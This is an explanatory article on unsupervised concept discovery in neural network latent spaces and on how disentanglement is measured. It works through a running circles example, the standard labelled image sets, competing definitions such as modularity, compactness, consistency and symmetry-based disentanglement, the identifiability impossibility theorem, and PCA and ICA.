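# Concept discovery in latent spaces and the measurement of disentanglement

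## Latent spaces, factors of variation and concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Concept discovery is the search, without labelled examples, for coordinates or directions in the space of these vectors that match something a person would recognise, such as colour or age. Disentanglement is the separation of the data's underlying properties within such a space, and researchers have devised various numerical scores to measure how cleanly a network achieves it.

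In a set of drawings of circles, only the size and the shade of grey vary, and a network maps each drawing to two numbers. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, Torcinovich et al., 2024) illustrates three possible arrangements. In an aligned arrangement, one number increases only with size and the other only with shade. In a rotated arrangement, size increases along one diagonal of the plane and shade along the other. Both numbers then change whenever either property changes, so neither represents size on its own, but no information is lost because a suitable sum of the two still gives the size. In a skewed arrangement, the directions of size and shade are no longer at right angles, and some circles (the largest light ones and the smallest dark ones) have no position in the space.

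### From factors to codes and back

Most work on disentanglement assumes that data are generated in two steps, as described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). The first step draws a vector z from a distribution P(z). The entries of z are the factors of variation, here size and shade. The second step draws an observation x, here the image, from the conditional distribution P(x|z). For the circles, size and shade determine every pixel, so the second step involves no chance and we can write x = g(z). If each circle had a random background, the same z could produce many different images. In both cases x has far more entries than z: a drawing of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, while z has two.

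An encoder is a function f, usually a neural network, that maps x to a vector. The vectors it produces make up its latent space. A code here is one coordinate of such a vector, as in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), though *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for the whole vector. Since x is g(z), the codes are f(g(z)), a function of the factors. Evaluating an encoder means asking what sort of function this is. In the aligned arrangement it does little more than rescale each factor, while in the rotated one it mixes them.

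A linear direction generalises a code. It is a fixed vector in the latent space, and a point's value along it is a weighted sum of the point's codes. A single code is the case where all the weight is on one coordinate. In the rotated arrangement, size corresponds to a linear direction that is not a single code.

One can also move along a direction by adding it to a vector. Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, trained an encoder f for this purpose. Given images a and b that differ in one respect, they computed f(b) − f(a), added it to the vector of a third image c, and used a second network, a decoder, to turn the result back into a picture. If b is a larger version of a, the result should be a larger c. The method worked tolerably for enlarging and shifting simple shapes but badly for rotating them. Adding the same difference repeatedly moves the vector in a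 straight line, whereas an object that keeps rotating returns to where it began. The squared pixel error of plain addition rose from 8.39 after one rotation step to 21.5 after four. A variant with extra network layers, which recomputed each step from the current position, rose only from 1.98 to 2.87. Treating a concept as a direction therefore suits properties that range from less to more, but does not quite suit angles or unordered categories.

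Researchers test whether a latent space holds a factor by training a probe, a small model that learns from labeled examples to predict the factor from the codes. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the latent space has a direction for the factor. A nonlinear probe, such as an ensemble of decision trees, can also detect more complex relations. Accurate prediction from all the latent dimensions together does not show that the factors are separated, because a linear probe recovers size as accurately from the rotated circles as from the aligned ones.

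### Information in bits

Many of the scores rest on two quantities from information theory, and a factor with two values is enough to explain them. Suppose every circle is either large or small, with equal odds. The entropy of the factor is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

H(z) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. For two equally likely values this comes to exactly one bit. If nine circles in ten are large, there is less to be unsure about and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

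Mutual information is the amount by which reading a code reduces that uncertainty:

I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z|c),

where H(z|c) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once c is known. A code that settles the size of an evenly split set of circles carries one bit about it, and a code unrelated to size carries zero. A code that names the right size nine times in ten, for large and small alike, carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

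To quantify how the rotated arrangement mixes size and shade, let size s and shade g each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the codes be c₁ = (s + g)/√2 and c₂ = (s − g)/√2. In a quarter of the drawings, c₁ is √2 and the circle must be large. In another quarter, c₁ is −√2 and the circle must be small. In the remaining half, c₁ is zero and the circle is equally likely to be large or small. Knowing c₁ therefore reduces the average uncertainty about size from one bit to half a bit, so c₁ carries half a bit of information about size. By the same calculation, c₁ carries half a bit about shade, and c₂ carries half a bit about each factor. In the aligned arrangement, each code would carry one bit about one factor and none about the other.

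Looking at codes one at a time can mislead, though. If the first code is a coin flip, and the second copies the first when the circle is large and reverses it when the circle is small, then neither code alone carries any information about size, but together they determine it.

In practice, codes take continuous values, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. Locatello and colleagues sort each code's values over 10,000 images into 20 bins and count how many fall in each. For one widely used score, they also divide by the factor's entropy, which puts a factor with two equally likely values (1 bit) on the same scale as one with six (2.6 bits).

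### Building a separated space, or searching an existing one

Some researchers train an encoder from scratch to separate factors of variation. They train it on unlabelled images, typically by having the network reconstruct each image from a small number of codes, with a penalty meant to push different factors onto different codes. *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019) describes the aim as capturing the features of a scene so that a change in one leaves the others unchanged. Scoring the result is fairly simple when a program generated the images, because the factors z behind each image x are recorded. An evaluator can compare these factors with the codes, using them as labels only for scoring and not for training.

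Other researchers search for concepts in the latent space of a model already trained for another purpose, such as classifying photographs or continuing a text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each of the model's internal vectors from a few directions. In this setting, no program drew z, and nobody has a list of the factors. As Joshi and colleagues point out, even the number of factors is unknown, and the codes usually outnumber them, often by a wide margin.

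More careful record-keeping would only partly help, because the factors in real data are correlated. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a collection of fruit pictures, where type of fruit and colour are different ideas but one largely predicts the other. If nearly everything yellow in the collection is a banana, a direction for yellow and a direction for banana will be hard to tell apart, and it is not obvious what the correct answer would be.

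There may also be several correct lists of concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit whose sensors reflect temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. An encoder that recovers temperature and current keeps all the information, but one that recovers all four quantities is also correct. Which description is appropriate depends on how it will be used, so inspecting the latent space will not show which to choose. People can label some concepts by hand and train probes for them, but this checks only the concepts they thought of.

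As a result, the precise measurements come mostly from small encoders and artificial images, but researchers most want to find concepts in large models, where the same measurements are hardest to make.

### The labelled image sets

Five image sets recur throughout this literature. In each of them somebody chose the factors in advance and varied them systematically.

| Set | Images of | Factors, with number of values | Size |
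|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | a white shape on black | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| Cars3D | computer models of cars | car model 183, rotation 24, camera elevation 4 | 17,568 |
| SmallNORB | toys, photographed | category 5, toy within category 10, elevation 9, azimuth 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 |
| Shapes3D | a solid object in a room | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
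| MPI3D | an object on a robot arm | colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 per version |

The size of each set is the product of the numbers of values in its row. Every combination occurs once, so the factors are exactly independent of one another, which removes the fruit problem by construction. No collection of photographs gathered in the ordinary way has this property.

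Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) call *dSprites* a "unit test" of disentanglement, which seems right. An encoder that cannot separate the position of a white heart from its size has a problem, but succeeding at this doesn't show much about how it would handle photographs. Burgess and Kim (2018) add colour and depth in *3D Shapes Dataset*, where the floor, wall and object each have their own hue. Later researchers made harder versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes, a noisy background, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. In those versions, the second step of the generative process is actually random.

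Some of these counts need qualification. Matthey and colleagues list colour as a sixth factor of dSprites, although it is always white. Huang and LeCun (2005), in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, describe SmallNORB as 48,600 pairs of pictures from two cameras, so a count of 48,600 images counts each pair once. Geyer and colleagues use only four of its factors and omit which of the ten toys in a category is shown, so each combination of labels covers ten different toys. For Cars3D, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, report 199 car models, but 183 fits the 17,568 images in the version listed above. These 183 models have no natural order, and it is unclear what it would mean to arrange them along a single code.

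In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) argue that rendered images lack the imperfections of real recordings, such as lens aberrations and the way real surfaces reflect light. To address this, they created the MPI3D dataset. They built a closed rig in which a robot arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras, and photographed every combination of the seven factors. They also rendered the same million or so scenes in a realistic and a crude version, so that researchers can train a model on simulated images and test it on the matching photographs. Each photograph still shows only one object, in a black box under constant light.

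### From factorial codes to disentangling

The idea is older than any of these image sets. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) tried to learn what Horace Barlow and colleagues had called a factorial code in 1989. Such a code represents an input with statistically independent symbols from which the input can be rebuilt, so the probability of the input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. In a scene with several objects that move independently, the values of neighbouring pixels on the same object rise and fall together, which makes a pixel representation highly redundant. A factorial code would give each object's position its own symbol.

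Schmidhuber's method trains two sets of networks with opposing objectives. For every unit of the representation, a predictor learns to guess the unit's output from the outputs of all the others, and training adjusts the units to make the predictors' errors as large as possible. Requiring only independence would allow a unit to always output the same value, but maximising the error rules this out because a constant is trivially predictable. The paper acknowledges that its experiments were toy ones.

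It also warns that a predictor trained on squared error learns the average value of a unit given the others, and for real-valued codes a constant average does not guarantee independence. The rotated circles are an example. With two-valued size and shade, c₂ must be zero whenever c₁ is ±√2, and must be ±√2 whenever c₁ is zero, so the codes depend on each other. But the average of c₂ is zero in every case, so the predictor can do no better than predict zero, and it does not detect the mixture.

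Schmidhuber's criterion concerns only how the codes relate to one another, but two decades later the emphasis had shifted to how they relate to the causes of the data. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012) considered photographs of faces, in which identity may affect the pixels more than expression does, even when the task is to recognise the expression. Engineers had usually dealt with this by designing invariant features, which do not respond to the unwanted factor. But features that do not respond to identity are useless for recognising people, so the designer has to know beforehand which task the features are for.

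Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made this into a general programme. They observed that light sources, shapes and materials act together to produce an image, and that a shadow can look like an edge where no object has one. Since nobody can be sure in advance which factors a later task will need, they recommended disentangling as many as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They expected the factors to be learned mainly from large amounts of unlabelled data, helped by broad assumptions about the world, for instance that only a few factors matter for any one input. They described it as an open question how to turn this goal into a training objective.

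A year later, Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) came closer to a definition. In it, a representation disentangles the factors if a linear transformation can recover them, ideally one that depends on only a few of the representation's elements. The rotated circles meet the linear condition perfectly, but recovering the size requires every code.

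## Three properties called disentanglement

The rotated circles meet one half of Bengio's 2013 definition and fail the other, so it helps to score the two halves separately.

Two pairs of researchers independently made such a split in 2018, each into three properties. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, called them modularity, compactness and explicitness. Carbonneau and colleagues use the second set of names in their review, so "disentanglement" refers only to the whole idea and not also to one of its parts.

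The definitions are easiest to state with a factor–code table, which has a row for each code and a column for each factor. Each entry gives how strongly that code and factor are related.

| Property | Condition | In the table | Eastwood and Williams's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | each code carries information about at most one factor | at most one non-zero entry per row | disentanglement |
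| Compactness | a single code carries each factor | one non-zero entry per column | completeness |
| Explicitness | a simple model can predict each factor's value from the codes | not visible | informativeness |

The two vocabularies nearly match. Ridgeway and Mozer count a factor as compact if it occupies "one or a few" codes, while Eastwood and Williams want exactly one. Informativeness is the error of whatever model the evaluator trains to predict the factors, and that model need not be simple.

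If a code has as many entries as factors, Eastwood and Williams's ideal is a reordered and rescaled copy of the factors. If it has more, the spare entries should carry no information about any factor.

### Each property without the others

Ridgeway and Mozer drew sixteen small codes to show that a code can have some of the properties without the others. The circles can show this too. Let size s and shade g each be +1 or −1, as before, and let "noise" be a random amount, drawn afresh for each code, large enough to make the two values overlap.

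| Codes | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, g | yes | yes | yes |
| s, s, g | yes | no | yes |
| s + noise, g + noise | yes | yes | no |
| 2s + g | no | yes | size only |
| s + noise, s + noise, g + noise | yes | no | no |
| 2s + g + noise | no | yes | no |
| (s + g)/√2, (s − g)/√2 | no | no | yes |

In the last three rows, one property holds and the other two fail.

The code 2s + g represents both factors with a single number, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Large circles have the two positive values, so a single threshold at zero recovers the size. The code also determines the shade, but the shades alternate along the line, so no single threshold recovers it. A code can therefore contain a full bit of information about a factor without being explicit about it.

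Whether a representation is explicit depends on the model used to decode it. Ridgeway and Mozer consider a factor with four values. If the values lie along one axis, a linear classifier cannot separate either of the middle values from the rest, because that takes two cuts. If the values are placed at the corners of a square, using two code dimensions, one cut can separate any value from the rest. The less compact arrangement is therefore more explicit for a linear classifier, but a classifier that fits a bell curve to each value recovers the values equally well from both.

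Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with varying pose and colour, and compared several networks, including a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to rebuild each image from its codes, and InfoGAN, which learns to generate images from codes and to recover the codes from the images. When a linear model predicted the factors from the codes, the normalised error was 0.37 for the VAE and 0.23 for InfoGAN. With a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, the order reversed, with errors of 0.09 for the VAE and 0.13 for InfoGAN. The VAE's codes contained the information, but in a form that a linear model could not fully extract.

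The properties also trade off against each other in trained networks. Ridgeway and Mozer tested the β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable penalty on its codes, on images of video-game characters. As they raised the penalty, modularity improved and explicitness got worse, which a single score for "disentanglement" would have hidden.

### Angles, copies and the case against compactness

Suppose an object's orientation θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. Storing it in one code is compact, but it puts 359 degrees and 1 degree at opposite ends of the scale even though the two images look almost the same. Storing it as the pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close together. The pair is modular but not compact, because it takes both codes to determine the angle (30 and 150 degrees, for example, have the same sine). Whether the pair is explicit depends again on how it is read out. A linear classifier can separate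 any one orientation from the others with a straight line, but no weighted sum of sine and cosine gives the angle in degrees.

Networks seem to learn this solution on their own. In the teapot experiment, several codes resembled sines and cosines of the viewing angle. InfoGAN used three codes for that angle, and the other models used more. Eastwood and Williams, who made completeness one of their criteria, concede that a model with normally distributed codes cannot accurately capture a circular factor in a single code.

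Ridgeway and Mozer go further and drop compactness from the defining properties. Besides the example of the angle, they argue that forcing a network towards a minimal code leaves so few possible solutions that training may get stuck, whereas redundancy allows many equivalent ones. Carbonneau and colleagues add that some factors, such as facial expression or the phonetic content of speech, are unlikely to fit on one dimension.

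The main argument for compactness is that it makes a representation easier to interpret, which Ridgeway and Mozer accept. Anyone who wants to inspect or change a property would rather deal with one number than forty. The objection to compactness is strongest against a rule of exactly one code per factor, and much weaker against a preference for as few codes as the factor's shape allows, such as one for size and two for an angle.

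Copies do less harm than mixtures, though both break the one-to-one match. If two codes both hold the size, as in the row s, s, g, a reader can trace each of them to the same factor, but editing only one copy creates a vector with two different sizes for the same circle. If one code combines size and shade, as in 2s + g, a reader must know how the factors were combined to interpret it, and a small change to the code may change the shade, the size or both. This difference is a good reason to treat modularity as the central property, as nearly everyone in this literature does.

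### Consistency and restrictiveness

Ridgeway and Mozer define modularity in terms of information, which is a problem when factors are correlated. In the fruit collection, a code that records only colour still carries information about the type of fruit, so it fails to be modular because of the correlation in the data rather than a flaw in the encoder.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by considering what happens to the codes when some factors vary and others stay fixed. It splits disentanglement into two conditions. In the circles example, code c₁ stands for size and c₂ for shade, and each is a function of the true size s and shade g.

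Consistency means that fixing a factor fixes its code. Draw one size, then draw two shades g and g′ from those that occur with that size. The code for size must not move:

E[(c₁(s, g) − c₁(s, g′))²] = 0,

where E is the average over many such draws.

Restrictiveness means that changing a factor changes only its own code. Draw one shade, then two sizes s and s′ that occur with it. The code for shade must not move:

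E[(c₂(s, g) − c₂(s′, g))²] = 0.

Size is disentangled if it is both consistent and restricted. Neither condition implies the other. If c₁ = s and c₂ = g + s, fixing the size fixes c₁, so size is consistent, but changing the size also changes c₂, so size is not restricted. If c₁ = s + g and c₂ = g, changing the size changes only c₁, so size is restricted, but c₁ also changes with the shade, so size is not consistent.

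Consistency resembles modularity, and restrictiveness resembles compactness, but Shu and colleagues warn against equating restrictiveness with either. The last example shows why. Size affects only c₁, but recovering it requires subtracting c₂ from c₁, so no single code is enough to determine size.

Consistency for any group of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the remaining factors, and if every factor is consistent, then every factor is disentangled. An evaluator can check the conditions using pairs of images that share a factor, without knowing the factor's value.

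In practice, consistency and restrictiveness tend to occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each with supervision for only one of the two conditions on one factor, and still found a strong correlation between them. They suspect this correlation has misled people into thinking that labeling a factor is enough to disentangle it, when labels guarantee only consistency. The two conditions don't always occur together, since a large public collection of trained models also included some that scored high on one and low on the other.

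### Starting from transformations

All of these definitions take a list of factors as given. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) tried to explain where the list comes from. They borrowed an approach from physics and started from transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest unchanged.

Their example is a small grid on which one object can move horizontally or vertically and change its hue. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the other, and the hues also run in a circle. These changes form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. This group G splits into three independent parts, G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

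Let h(w) be the vector that results from rendering a state of the world w and encoding the image. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation t in G has a counterpart that acts on the latent space.
2. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same vector as encoding it and then applying the counterpart: h(t·w) = t·h(w).
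3. The latent space divides into independent subspaces, one for each part of the group, and each part moves only its own subspace.

In a linear disentangled representation, each counterpart is also a matrix multiplication. For a grid with N positions on each side and N hues, Higgins and colleagues give a solution that places each of the three properties on its own circle:

h(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

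Each entry is a sine–cosine pair written as one complex number. Moving the object one step to the right rotates the first pair by 1/N of a full turn, so N steps bring it back to the start. Adding a fixed vector, as Reed and colleagues did in their analogy experiments, can never bring it back. A VAE variant that Higgins and colleagues trained on the grid separated the three properties fairly well, but laid each one out along a straight line and lost the wrap-around.

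Under this definition, the sine and cosine of an angle together count as one unit, because a subspace can have any number of dimensions and any choice of axes within it. The definition therefore does not require strict compactness.

It also shows that some lists of factors cannot be fully separated. An object's orientation can naturally be described by its rotations about three axes, but these rotations cannot each have their own code because they are not independent parts of a group. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then another leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. The three rotations must therefore share one subspace, though that subspace can still be separate from colour.

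However, the definition does not specify which split to use. Horizontal and vertical position can count as two parts or one, and a representation that mixes them is disentangled only if they count as one. Some symmetry groups can even be split in ways that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues call the sensible splits "natural" and assume that the structure of the world determines them, but leave finding them to later work. They suggest that an agent could do so by acting and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

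Positions and hues fit the scheme well, but the shapes in dSprites fit it badly, because no obvious transformation turns a square into an ellipse and, applied again, turns the ellipse into a heart. One can invent a cycle through the three shapes, but it would be as arbitrary as an ordering of the 183 car models.

### The same encoder against two lists

The circuit that Joshi and colleagues describe, with its four measurable quantities and two degrees of freedom, shows how much depends on the list. Two laws connect the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

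R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material responds to heat.

An encoder with two codes, one equal to the temperature T and the other to the current I, is modular, compact and explicit if the evaluator lists only temperature and current as factors. It fails all three criteria if the evaluator also lists resistance and voltage. It is not modular because the temperature code also determines the resistance, and it is not compact because voltage depends on both codes. It is not fully explicit because voltage is the product of current and resistance, which a linear probe cannot reproduce exactly from the codes.

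An encoder with codes for R and V also keeps all the information, since the current is V/R. It is perfect if the listed factors are resistance and voltage, but if they are temperature and current, its voltage code mixes the two.

The other definitions have the same problem. Resampling cannot distinguish a code for temperature from a code for resistance, because fixing the temperature also fixes the resistance. The symmetry-based definition puts temperature and resistance in one subspace, which seems right, since neither changes without the other. But it does not specify whether "warming the circuit" means warming it at constant current or at constant voltage, and the two choices give different splits. An engineer using a battery and one using a constant-current supply would reasonably choose differently, and the data do not determine which choice to make.

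### Factors and concepts

A factor is something that varies in the data, whereas a concept is something a person can recognise and name. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) models the two separately. In this model, the factors cause the image, the machine turns the image into codes, and a person looking at the same image forms their own concepts.

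These concepts need not match the factors. A colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that helped to produce the picture. Most people notice that an apple is red but could not name the biological processes that ripened it and gave it that colour. The vocabulary also varies from person to person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for the patient.

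A perfectly modular code can mean nothing to people because it tracks a factor for which they have no concept. It can also be hard to interpret when the factor is familiar. Suppose a code stores the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, as 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. It depends only on size, and no other code depends on size, so it is both modular and compact. A decision tree can recover the size from it without error. But a person who enlarges the shape step by step sees the number alternately fall and rise, and would have a hard time working out that it stands for size.

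Marconato and colleagues describe what is missing as name transfer. A person who can vary each concept separately and watch the codes can attach the name "size" to a code if it responds only to size and they can predict how it responds. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to a causal form of modularity. For the second, they require the code to rise steadily, or fall steadily, on average as the concept's value increases. They call the two conditions together alignment.

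A linear probe would detect the shuffled sizes, so explicitness overlaps with interpretability as long as the probe is simple. But no probe can reveal that a factor isn't a concept, because it is trained on the evaluator's list of factors. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) treats interpretability as a distinct property, alongside informativeness and separability, which seems safer.

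Alignment restricts the form of the codes less than compactness does. Marconato and colleagues allow one code for temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, since a person can trace both to the same concept. They also allow a block of codes to represent a block of related concepts, such as a position in polar coordinates, if a person can follow the conversion. A block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would not qualify.

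Some evidence suggests that people can understand modular codes in practice. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes a user study in which people adjusted a model's codes to reproduce a target. Their performance distinguished disentangled models from entangled ones, and they felt they understood models built from the true factors much better than ordinary autoencoders. The pattern continued on handwritten digits, which have no known list of true factors. Participants in that test gave similar labels to the codes of the models they felt they understood.

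## When unlabelled data can determine the factors

People can name a modular code once they have one, but a method that works from unlabelled images has to find it first. Without any record of size or shade, it can find the aligned circles rather than the rotated ones only if something about the images favours one arrangement over the other.

Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a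 standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Neither more tosses nor a better fitting method can distinguish the two settings, because the model gives both the same chance of heads.

### Two bell curves, rotated

Let size s and shade g be independent, and let each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

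p(s, g) = (1/2π) exp(−(s² + g²)/2).

Now take the rotated codes c₁ = (s + g)/√2 and c₂ = (s − g)/√2. Squaring and adding them gives c₁² + c₂² = s² + g², and the change of axes stretches nothing, so the density of the codes is

p(c₁, c₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2).

The codes are two independent standard normals, as size and shade are, but enlarging a circle by one unit raises both codes by 0.71.

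When size and shade took only two values each, the mixture could be detected because c₂ had to be zero whenever c₁ was not. With normally distributed factors, it can't be detected. One program could pick a size and a shade and then draw the circle. Another could pick c₁ and c₂, compute the size as (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and the shade as (c₁ − c₂)/√2, and then draw the circle. Both would produce the same pictures equally often, so nobody who had only the pictures could tell which program was running. Factor analysts have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. Variational autoencoders usually assume normally distributed codes too, which is the worst case for identifying the factors.

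### The impossibility theorem

The difficulty is not peculiar to bell curves, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved. Suppose z has at least two factors, and its density is a product of one density per factor. Then infinitely many one-to-one functions f map the possible values of z onto themselves in such a way that

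- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- at almost every point, changing any single factor changes every entry of f(z), so ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

The proof converts any such distribution into the Gaussian case and back:

1. Replace each factor's value by its rank, the proportion of cases with a smaller value. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each rank into a standard normal value.
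3. Rotate, using any orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. The result is again a set of independent standard normals.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only the rotation mixes the coordinates, since the other steps treat each one separately. For example, a set of circles might have sizes and shades that are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A circle with size 0.50 and shade 0.84 becomes (0, 1) on the bell-curve scale, (0.71, 0.71) after a clockwise rotation by 45 degrees, and (0.76, 0.76) at the end. A circle with the same shade but size 0.84 ends at (0.92, 0.50). Changing only the size therefore changes both new coordinates.

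To get from here to a claim about learning takes a few more premises:

1. The factors are independent and have a density.
2. The method receives separate images, each drawn afresh, and nothing else.
3. Any way of turning factors into images is admissible.
4. So for every world with factors z, there is a second world with factors f(z), in which the image-maker first undoes f and then draws as before. The two worlds produce the same images equally often.
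5. The method receives the same data in both worlds and therefore returns the same encoder.
6. No encoder can be aligned with both z and f(z), because every entry of one depends on every entry of the other.

The method must therefore fail in at least one of the two worlds.

Versions of this argument are much older. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. The first code can be any quantity, for instance size plus shade. The second code is then, for each circle, the share of circles with the same sum that have a lower value of shade. This share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is, so it is independent of the first code, and the two codes together still determine the circle. Since the choice of the first code was arbitrary, independence alone cannot single out any quantity as a true factor. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence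 and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to build families of such solutions when nothing restricts the mixing, and their longer 1999 version became the standard reference. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit second set of factors, each of which depends on every factor in the first set.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one, because the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, whereas real images come from particular ones. A generator that must first undo f is usually more complicated than one that need not, so a network that fits simple functions more easily than complicated ones might well recover the true factors. Locatello and colleagues accept this, but point out that the method must be biased towards some solutions and the data must happen to suit that bias. They trained thousands of models to test whether ordinary autoencoders and ordinary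 image datasets meet both conditions.

Premise 1 requires the factors to have a density. In the labelled image sets each factor takes only a few values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the ambiguity remains. If size and shade are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, their product is also +1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of shade. The product and shade together determine the circle just as well as size and shade do. The frequencies therefore give no reason to treat "large" as a more basic property than "large and dark, or small and light".

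### What a guarantee returns

Even a favourable theorem cannot guarantee exact recovery of the factors, because the data don't determine the order or units of the codes. Each guarantee therefore holds only up to a class of transformations, called an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues list three standard equivalence classes and apply each to their circuit, which has temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

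| Class | Codes, as a function of the factors z | In the circuit | What someone learns from a single code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | z reordered, each entry multiplied by a constant | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | one factor, up to its unit and sign |
| Elementwise nonlinear | z reordered, each entry passed through its own smooth invertible function | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | one factor's values in order, but not the distances between them |
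| Affine | Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | A(T, R, I, V)ᵀ | nothing dependable |

The rotated circles fall in the affine class, which is enough for linear probes but useless to someone who inspects codes one at a time. The middle class also has a weaker form. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models, theory guarantees recovery of only the square of each factor. A code for the squared deviation from average size would have the same value for a circle far above the average and one equally far below it.

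Researchers need to know which class a theorem guarantees before they choose a score, because a score designed for one class gives misleading results for encoders from another.

### PCA and ICA

If a latent space is right up to an affine map, what remains is to choose the axes. Two classical methods do this.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, by computing the eigenvectors of the codes' covariance matrix. If size has variance 4 and shade has variance 1, the rotated codes each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The eigenvectors of that matrix lie along the two diagonals of the plane, with variances 4 and 1, so PCA undoes the rotation. If size and shade both have variance 1, the covariance is zero and PCA could return any two perpendicular directions. So PCA has a unique answer only when the variances differ.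 Even then, the answer matches the factors only if they are uncorrelated and already lie at right angles in the latent space, and a network that wasn't trained to meet these conditions probably won't.

Independent component analysis (ICA) requires the factors to be fully independent, but their directions need not be at right angles. It assumes that the data are x = As, where s holds the independent factors and A is an invertible matrix. Roughly speaking, a sum of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than its parts are. For example, adding two uniformly distributed factors with equal weights gives a triangular distribution. ICA therefore looks for the directions along which the data are least like a bell curve.

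A short calculation shows why the answer is unique. If size and shade are independent, the log density of the rotated codes is

log p(c₁, c₂) = log p_s((c₁ + c₂)/√2) + log p_g((c₁ − c₂)/√2).

If the rotated codes were also independent, this would equal a function of c₁ plus a function of c₂, and its mixed derivative would vanish:

∂² log p / ∂c₁∂c₂ = ½[(log p_s)″(s) − (log p_g)″(g)] = 0.

Size and shade vary freely, so this can hold everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. Both log densities are then quadratic, which is true only of Gaussians. If the factors have any other distribution, the rotated codes depend on each other and ICA can reject them. In general, if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, ICA recovers them up to permutation and rescaling. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because ICA allows only linear mixing, and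 the four-step construction is nonlinear.

### Searching a latent space that already exists

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) extends these results to concept discovery. It starts with a trained encoder that maps images, generated from K factors z, to a vector e of K codes. The search returns a matrix M with one concept direction per row, and it succeeds if Me equals z up to permutation and rescaling, which is the strongest guarantee. This is possible only if the factors already exist as directions, so that e = Dz for some invertible matrix D, which is the affine guarantee.

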